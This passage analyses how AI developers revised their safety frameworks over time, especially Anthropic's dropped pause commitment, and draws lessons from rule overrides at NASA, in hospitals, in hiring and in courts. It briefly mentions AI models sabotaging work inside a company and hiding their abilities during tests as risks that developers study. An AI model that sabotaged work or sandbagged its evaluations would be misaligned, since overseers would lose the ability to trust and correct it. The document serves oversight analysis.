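| February 2026 | Anthropic | Conditional delays replace the pause commitment | Looser | Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month |
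| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports, covering some internal models | Stricter | As above |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite announced, with no new text by late November | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra in September, GPT-6.2 in November |

Counting the rows would be misleading, because a longer interval between tests matters much less than the loss of a commitment to pause.

### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

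In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

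The first version gave Anthropic little room to use competitors' behavior as a reason to loosen its rules. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

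The second version, from October 2024, widened this exit, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their comparison for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and this created a serious risk for the world. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. The changelog for that version describes eleven notable changes but omits this one. No changelog entry mentions the promise about finances, which had disappeared by May 2025, leaving a milder promise to prepare "internal stakeholders" for the possibility of a pause.

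Anthropic published its list of first-year lapses on the same day as the second version of its policy. In three of the four cases, it changed the rule it had failed to meet: it doubled the interval between tests, clarified which tests it had to use, and dropped the fixed safety buffer. For the fourth lapse, weak elicitation, the remedy was instead to keep better track of the gaps.

Anthropic's reasons were sensible. It had found that the three-month schedule led staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. But a company that regularly relaxes the requirements it misses will have an excellent compliance record, so anyone reading that record also needs to see the old rules.

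### The insider footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, the stricter of the two it had defined, is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

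The new definitions make this change larger than it first appears. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no unusual skills or foreign contacts counts as sophisticated if they can request access, so the standard stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had described the change on its web page as a "minor revision".

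Anthropic gives a reason in its changelog. The weapons threat behind the standard involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak a more likely route to this than theft. Only a few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. For models that automate AI research, it was mostly worried about sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft. The first part of this explanation is incomplete, because a single employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may think this very unlikely, but it doesn't say so there.

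The timing fits two explanations. Staff about to certify a security standard for the first time would naturally review its wording and find requirements that were too strict. They might also have found that the company couldn't meet the old wording before the launch. A dated assessment against the October text would settle the question, because if Anthropic already met the old standard, it didn't need the revision to deploy Claude Opus 4.

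When Stelling and colleagues assessed the industry's frameworks in December 2025, they found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. The insider footnote at least came with an argument, but Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog for widening its exit clause or dropping its promise about finances.

### What replaced the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment.

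Anthropic will delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

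Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so Anthropic has not promised to delay. Yet this is close to the situation that it considers most worrying and gives as its reason for the rewrite, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue.

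Both commitments also apply only to highly capable models. For now, a model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. For less capable models, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide even these protections.

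The rewrite also removed a threshold two weeks after Anthropic concluded, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it. Under the previous policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Later models no longer have to be tested against this threshold. The removal probably changed little for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had just published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and version 3.0 added a new category for sabotage.

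Anthropic did not explain some of the other removals. Williams and Freund note that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had never made a full threshold but had promised to keep assessing. They suggest that the company may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has continued to build cybersecurity safeguards, as it did for Fable 5.2, but this policy no longer includes a reason for building them.

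Several parts of version 3.0 are stricter. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must acknowledge significant risks from its models even when competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If this comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the earlier exit clause, the board had to approve a change to the policy but only had to consult the trust. If a competitor finds a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

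Anthropic has since published three smaller revisions. Version 3.1 is hard to classify as stricter or looser. It specified that the research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if researchers become twice as productive with the same computing power, the pace of progress may well fall short of doubling. Anyone who had read the threshold as doubled productivity would now expect it to apply later. Version 3.2 is stricter because it strengthened the trust's role in external reviews. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a stricter or a looser threshold.

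### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed a model to be deployed only if its risk scored "medium" or below after safeguards. In April 2025, the company replaced that score with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both standards depend on OpenAI's own judgement, and a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either, so the new standard may not be as much weaker as its wording suggests.

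The difference between the two rules is hard to measure, as in the case of GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2023 rule, its safeguards would have had to lower its cybersecurity score two levels, from critical to medium. OpenAI might have concluded that they did, but it never had to make that finding, so nobody can compare the two rules on this model.

Other changes in April 2025 are easier to classify as looser or stricter. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics that don't trigger the same requirements. The clause on rivals' releases loosened the framework too. A stricter change was that the company began studying whether models hide their abilities during tests or undermine safeguards, although these were also only research topics.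 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after publishing the new text.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules in August 2026 but has kept releasing models without publishing the new text. Its practice may already have changed. If so, readers who later compare the two published versions will date the change too late. OpenAI could prevent this by stating, for each release until then, which version it applied and where it departed from that version.

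In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical level for models that could be misused to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that had reached its levels for AI research. Both changes make the rules stricter, though Google still decides which internal deployments are large enough to need a review.

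### The case for Anthropic's rewrite

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic argues that the old policy had run into three problems. The policy's thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

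Some future safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. Finally, it had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government has mostly moved in the opposite direction.

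Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for it, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic is to blame for this.

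He is also more direct than his employer, Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, he calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in version 3.0. The company's announcement does not use the word "pause".

One argument for the rewrite applies to every gate where the developer judges its own results. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it, so a strict consequence can lead it to measure less honestly. Williams and Freund see three options for a company in this position. It could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exit clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite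 but came to view it more favourably after studying it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

Critical commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* see the rewrite as a broken promise. One recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees called the policy binding. Another expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between danger and pausing, and believes people made career decisions because of that link. Karnofsky replies that anyone should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Another commenter objects that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

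The documents support the critics for the first year. The 2023 text stated the commitment in bold type, explicitly ruled out using competitors as an excuse, and allowed an exception only in a global emergency. From October 2024, the commitment depended on what other companies did, but readers could learn this only from a footnote.

Anthropic's three reasons also differ in how much they justify. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better ones, but they didn't require Anthropic to give up pausing, because under the old policy it treated a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise. The impossible safeguards are a better reason, since a pause that lasts until one company can keep out the world's best spies might never end. But this reason applies only to the highest levels, and Anthropic dropped the commitment for every level.

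The collective problem matters most. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies took the lead, the world could be less safe, and Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real. Believing this is also convenient for a company that profits from staying at the frontier. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

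Revising a rule openly is better than keeping it and ignoring it, but Anthropic had not yet had to choose between the two. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that careful developers had not yet had to stop while others carried on, which means it withdrew a promise because it expected the promise to become too hard to keep. Withdrawing it early was more honest than waiting for a model to fail, but now nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it postponed training its next model, but competitors and regulators can't count on it to do so.

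### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A company could publish a marked-up text thirty days before a looser rule takes effect, giving its staff and outsiders time to object. A justified change should withstand those objections. Stricter rules could apply at once. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so critics could comment only after the company had made its decision.

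The company should give a reason for every clause it loosens, and the reason has to apply to that clause. Anthropic's account of biological testing helps explain why it wanted more flexible thresholds, but not why its policy no longer covers nuclear weapons. It also helps to ask whether the reason would be just as good if no launch were approaching. The argument about collective action would be, and the argument about insiders might be, but Anthropic made that one eight days before it needed the narrower standard.

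Companies often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it, so a suspiciously timed revision doesn't prove a bad motive. The company can address the suspicion by assessing any model already in testing under both the old and new versions of the rule. If the model passes both, the revision made no difference to that release. If it passes only the new version, the company has in effect granted an exception and should record it as one.

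The people who approve a rule change should include some who don't depend on the launch, and all of them need to know which models the change would affect. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, but that is a weak check if the directors see only the new wording. Before voting on the insider footnote, for example, they would have needed to know whether Claude Opus 4 met the old standard.

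## Learning from overrides in other fields

AI developers have published too few exceptions to show whether exceptions have become routine. NASA, hospitals, employers and courts have longer records. Researchers have used these records to study how often people override a rule or recommendation, whether the overrides are wrong on average, and whether they become more common over time. These are separate questions, and how often people override doesn't show whether they are right to do so. For example, a doctor who dismisses nine warnings out of ten may be right every time.

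### Six waivers before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the space shuttle. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the failure to decisions going back to the 1970s.

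Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but NASA kept the basic design. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. Nobody reported this at the headquarters review before the next flight, and the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

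In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once pressure had bent the joint. This meant the joint violated a shuttle program rule that such systems must survive a failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two officials told the commission that NASA issued the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who approved it denied any connection. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, although the waiver did not mention this belief.

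After more erosion in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and managers accepted erosion based on this margin of about 5%. Then a ring on an April 1985 flight lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too. Engineers discovered this when they took the joint apart on 25 June, eight days after another shuttle had launched.

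Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, responded in July by imposing a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's definition, the constraint should have stayed in force until NASA solved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at each flight readiness review, the series of meetings at which NASA and its contractors certified a shuttle for launch. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, understood it to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. After five of the six flights, inspectors found erosion or signs of heat on the booster seals.

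Marshall also logged the constraint against the wrong joint. It covered the joint at the booster's nozzle, where the ring had failed, but not the joints between the segments, where the backup was less reliable and where the Challenger failure occurred.

By then the constraint had disappeared from the tracking system. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and Russell wrote a memo recommending closure although engineers were still looking for a solution. He told the commission he did so "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but on 23 January staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Challenger launched five days later with no open constraint and no seventh waiver on record.

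The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring concerns, but the readiness papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention them. NASA had a record of the problem, but it stayed with the people granting the waivers.

### Foam before Columbia

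The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing. NASA's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the tank attached to the shuttle. The ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures.

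When NASA noticed that a shuttle's fuel tank had lost foam from its bipod ramp, it at first recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. But staff gradually accepted weaker grounds for closing these anomalies. After the first bipod foam loss, in 1983, they closed the anomaly because they had repaired the damaged tiles, and the closure papers did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, one office closed another loss as an "accepted flight risk", while another office concluded it was not a safety issue. That year NASA also launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight. By 1993, staff were describing foam debris as "in-family", meaning it was within past experience.

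In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly, but managers assigned an "action" instead. The report was due on 5 December, after the next launch, which was planned for 10 November. Managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

NASA's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies before the next launch, but not of problems classified as "actions." Managers had classified the October foam loss as an action, so the papers for Columbia's readiness review left it out and nobody needed a waiver.

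### How a departure becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from their own safety standard as normal. She describes a cycle that NASA repeated many times before the Challenger disaster.

The cycle starts with a sign of danger, such as a burned O-ring. Managers officially acknowledge the problem, and engineers review the evidence and conclude that the design can tolerate the damage. Managers then officially accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next burned O-ring comes back, engineers compare it with the damage they accepted last time. They should compare it with the original standard, which allowed no damage.

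Small steps can add up quickly in this way. Suppose reviewers accept any result that is at most 10% worse than the last one they accepted. After eight rounds, they could accept a result more than twice as bad as the first ($1.1^8 \approx 2.14$). A reviewer who saw only the latest comparison would have little reason to object.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why years of warnings did not break the cycle. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Other signals seemed weak because the circumstances were unusual. In January 1985, for example, hot gas got past the first ring after record cold in Florida, and engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. Once damage became frequent, people took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

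NASA's managers took safety seriously enough to halt flights for defects that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But under budget and schedule pressure, they would not delay flights for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand.

Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem without anyone deliberately concealing it. Senior reviewers relied on information from the project's own engineers, and each level passed a shorter version to the level above. After the cold launch of January 1985, a Marshall review received an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a concern. The headquarters version was a single page that did not mention temperature.

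On this account, NASA's staff were mostly following the rules and took this as evidence that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. A gatekeeper who looks only for missing signatures would therefore miss the drift, because people can sign every exception properly and still justify each one by the last.

### Whether the drift is plain only in hindsight

Investigators work backwards from an accident, so they already know which fault mattered. NASA's engineers had to find it among many others, because the shuttle had unexpected faults on every mission. Nobody has counted how many of the faults NASA accepted turned out to be harmless, so the Challenger and Columbia accidents show how accepting a fault can lead to disaster, but not how often it does.

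The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers believed each flight was safe. The board wrote that their decisions seemed correct when taken one at a time.

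The same chapter of the board's report applies Vaughan's theory to both accidents, but it is not independent support because Vaughan largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. According to the chapter, NASA also reduced the joint's official danger rating before the Challenger accident, but lists cited by the earlier commission show that NASA made the rating more serious in 1982. The commission's dated documents suggest that the commission is right. If so, the drift was in how managers interpreted the rating, since they kept relying on the backup ring even after NASA had officially acknowledged the greater danger.

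The hindsight objection is weaker where people had the evidence at the time. One ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum of 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated, so the error in the calculation was visible before any accident. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people.

Temperature is another example. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights on which these joints had shown damage. Those flights had taken place at joint temperatures between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, because there was damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven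 damaged ones is

$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626},$$

or about 1 in 300. Challenger's joint was at 31°F.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found no paper trail of growing concern about foam like the one booster engineers had left before Challenger, so hindsight probably plays a larger part in judgements of Columbia's managers. But those managers could have known that their reasons for continuing to fly were poor. Their slides wrongly described the design of the bipod ramp as unchanged.

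### Why a run of safe outcomes proves little

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. Suppose every flight had the same independent chance of loss, $p$. The probability of 24 safe flights is then $(1-p)^{24}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

The safe flights alone could therefore not rule out a risk of nearly 12% per flight. The actual risk was probably lower. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or 1.8%, and at that rate it would have had about a 65% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Even at a risk of 4% per flight, it would have had a 38% chance, so a vehicle that is far too dangerous could easily have a record this good.

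People can also make a record look more reassuring by counting the wrong events. In October 2002, NASA argued in its slides that foam had not seriously damaged the shuttle in 112 flights, three of which had known foam loss from the bipod ramp. Those 112 flights give an upper bound of 2.6% on the chance of serious damage per flight. But managers needed to know how dangerous it was when a large piece came off, and only the three flights with known bipod foam loss count as evidence on that. They give an upper bound of 63%. With the six earlier losses that the accident board eventually identified, the bound is still 39%.

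All six flights under Mulloy's waivers were also safe, so the bound for a flight under a waiver is 39% too. That figure holds only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. NASA had never launched a shuttle with its joints anywhere near 31°F, so the record contained no direct evidence about the conditions Challenger faced.

NASA had better evidence than a count of safe landings, because engineers could inspect the seals after almost every flight. Before January 1984, they found damage in a joint between segments on one of nine flights. They then raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks, and found damage on more than half of the later missions, an increase that a count of lost shuttles would not have shown. The higher pressure was probably blowing holes in the putty that protected the seals.

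### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors about possible problems with a prescription, such as an allergy or a dose that is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Doctors can usually override the warning by giving a reason. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) studied 157,483 such warnings from about two million prescriptions over three years. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

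The averages hide a large difference between types of alert. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. Many allergy alerts may have been unnecessary because the records often listed old or mild reactions. A hospital that monitored only the override rate would not learn that doctors were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts.

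A second study by Nanji and colleagues (2018), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, had similar results in a teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. The patients and the mix of alerts differed between the two studies, so the higher override rate in this one does not mean that doctors had become more careless. In both studies, researchers judged whether overrides were reasonable, not whether they harmed patients.

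Many doctors believe that frequent alerts wear them down. Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

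This looks like fatigue, but dismissals may also cause some of the repetition. If a patient has refused a vaccine, for example, the software may keep reminding the doctor, who will keep dismissing the reminder for the same good reason. The researchers also followed a newly introduced alert and found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to it over time. So the study suggests that repeated alerts are less effective, but it does not show that people inevitably start to ignore a warning as they get used to it.

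### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Even when outsiders can count overrides, they often can't tell whether the person making them knew something that the test missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) approached this problem in *Discretion in Hiring* by studying 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still choose whom to hire. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one while a yellow or green one was available. They adjusted for each manager's applicant pool, since a manager with no green applicants cannot pass one over.

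Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%, but frequent exceptions reduced this benefit. With similar applicants to choose from, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made those exceptions because they noticed something valuable in interviews, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers' hires.

The result is an average across managers' exceptions, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent. Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire. Some apparent exceptions may not have been decisions to override the test, for instance if the green applicant had already taken another job. The study does not show whether managers made more exceptions over time.

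### Judges and risk scores

The clearest evidence of a rule losing its effect comes from Kentucky. In 2011, the state required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default was release without cash bail, but judges could override it if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018) studied the rule in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data from more than a million criminal cases.

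At first, judges changed how they set bail, although the share of defendants released rose only slightly. They then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A company that checked its new gate only in the first few months could therefore overestimate how well it works.

Stevenson's study shows that a recommendation's influence can fade, but it can't settle whether judges were wrong each time they returned to old habits. After the reform, more defendants missed court dates or committed crimes while awaiting trial. Some judges may have relied less on the default because they had seen it go wrong.

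Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) address that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved well if released, and the same problem affects AI releases. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use what happened to defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

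One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. Banning all overrides would have lost these judges' better decisions, but giving every judge the same discretion would lead to mostly bad overrides.

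### Which study answers which question

| Evidence | Are overrides frequent? | Are they wrong on average? | Does their use grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Six waivers of one constraint in a row | Cannot say, because the case was chosen for its outcome | Managers accepted increasing damage |
| Columbia | NASA repeatedly accepted foam loss | Cannot say, for the same reason | Staff handled foam loss more and more casually |
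| Nanji and colleagues | Yes, 53% of outpatient alerts and 73% of the main hospital alerts | About 40% to 47% were inappropriate, with large differences by type | Not tested |
| Ancker and colleagues | Not the main question | Not tested | Less acceptance with more repeats, but no decline for a new alert |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Varied by manager | Yes, judged by how long workers stayed | Not tested |
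| Stevenson | Judges often departed from the default | Unclear | Yes, the reform's effect on bail faded |
| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Not the main question | Yes for 90% of judges, no for 10% | Not tested |

The evidence that overrides are often wrong is stronger than the evidence that they become more common. The hiring and court studies compare many decision-makers and measure what happened afterwards. The evidence that overrides become more common comes mainly from two disasters and one state's courts, and the newly introduced medical alert is a counterexample.

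### How far the findings apply to AI releases

Hospitals and courts make thousands of similar decisions, whereas an AI developer may make a dozen major ones in a year. Suppose a company grants exceptions in two of 12 decisions one year and four of 12 the next. If the six exceptions had fallen at random among the 24 decisions, at least four would have landed in the second year 32% of the time. The company would struggle to tell from such small numbers whether exceptions were becoming routine or the rate had doubled by chance.

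The harms that matter most are also rare. Hoffman, Kahn and Li could measure job tenure for every worker, but most risky AI releases will probably cause no catastrophe. If exceptions doubled the chance of a serious incident from 0.5% to 1% per release, researchers would need about 4,700 releases with exceptions and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company will have that many releases, so researchers would have to study less serious events, such as successful jailbreaks, which may have different causes from the worst harms.

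Feedback may arrive too late to correct the next decision. NASA launched another shuttle before opening the joint with the failed ring, even though it had the hardware and knew where to look. An AI developer may never find out what someone did with a model's advice, and a successor could be in use before anyone discovers the first misuse of the old model. A company that holds a model back also doesn't learn whether the release would have been safe. The method Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used to deal with such missing outcomes requires many similar cases and nearly random assignment, and AI releases have neither.

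Each new model also changes the risk. The bound for 24 safe flights assumes that the chance of loss stays the same, which was doubtful for the shuttle and is much less plausible for models whose abilities grow with each version. A weak biology safeguard may do no harm on a model that knows little biology, but twenty safe releases of such models would be no evidence that the safeguard is good enough for a more capable model.

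The managers and judges in these studies overruled a statistical score that researchers could check against thousands of outcomes, whereas a chief executive who releases a model against advice overrules colleagues whose record nobody has measured. So the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm can't be used to estimate how often an AI executive is wrong.

Vaughan's mechanism may be the finding that applies best, because it doesn't depend on large numbers or a stable technology. It requires only that people judge each new departure against the last one they accepted, and that their superiors see a shortened version of the evidence. Both can happen in a company that has released five models.

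## Checking whether exceptions have become routine

When people judge each exception against the last one, every exception can look reasonable even as standards drift. Someone has to read the whole register together to notice the drift. A quarterly review is often enough, and the reviewer should be someone who approved none of the exceptions.

### Reviewing the whole register

The reviewer needs an independently compiled list of all gate checks as well as the exceptions, and has to decide what counts as one check before seeing the totals. If a company tests 12 releases against 20 requirements each, it can count 12 checks or 240. If three of those releases have one exception each, the exception rate is 25% by the first count and 1.25% by the second.

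Next, the reviewer marks each exception as open, closed, renewed or expired. They then sort the exceptions by requirement, calculate the measures below and compare the results with an earlier period. They read the files behind any unusual figure before recommending a repair, a change to the requirement, stricter approval or no action.

| Measure | Calculation | What a high figure may mean | What it leaves open |
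|---|---|---|---|
| Exception rate | Exceptions divided by all gate checks | The company relies on exceptions more than before | Whether they were justified |
| Share of requests granted | Approvals divided by requests, with withdrawn requests listed separately | Approvers seldom refuse | Whether staff file only strong requests |
| Renewals | Share of exceptions extended at least once, and the longest series of extensions | Temporary permission is becoming permanent | Whether the repair was unusually hard |
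| Age past expiry | Days an exception stayed in use after its end date | The switch-off failed | Whether anyone came to harm |
| Repeats | Exceptions to one requirement divided by checks of that requirement | The requirement has stopped working | Whether the requirement or the models are at fault |
| Clustering | Exception rate in the week before a launch date, compared with other weeks | Deadlines affect approvals | Whether harder cases arrive late |
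| Bunching | Results just inside a limit, compared with results just outside it | Staff adjust or repeat tests to get a pass | Whether they improved the model instead |
| Later harm | Incidents per million uses after exceptions, compared with ordinary passes | Exceptions let through riskier models | Whether the exception caused the difference |

A low overall exception rate can hide a requirement that nobody enforces any more. Suppose a company grants six exceptions in 240 checks, a rate of 2.5%. If all six concern a requirement that applied only six times, the company has waived that requirement every time, as NASA did with the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters.

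Age past expiry is easier to interpret than most of the other measures. If an exception ended on 25 March and the function stayed on until 2 April, the control failed for eight days. The share of requests granted is harder to interpret. An approver who grants 19 requests out of 20 may be careless, or staff may have learned which requests are hopeless and stopped filing them.

### Deadlines, near misses and later harm

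Exceptions usually cluster before launches because most tests take place then, so the reviewer should compare exceptions per test instead of total exceptions. If 20 of a company's 30 exceptions came in the week before a launch, but so did 300 of its 450 tests, the rate was 6.7% both in that week and at other times.

Deadlines may affect ordinary approvals too. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even without explicit quotas or incentives to do so. Cohen and colleagues (2021) reported that December accounted for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. An even spread over the year would give about 8%.

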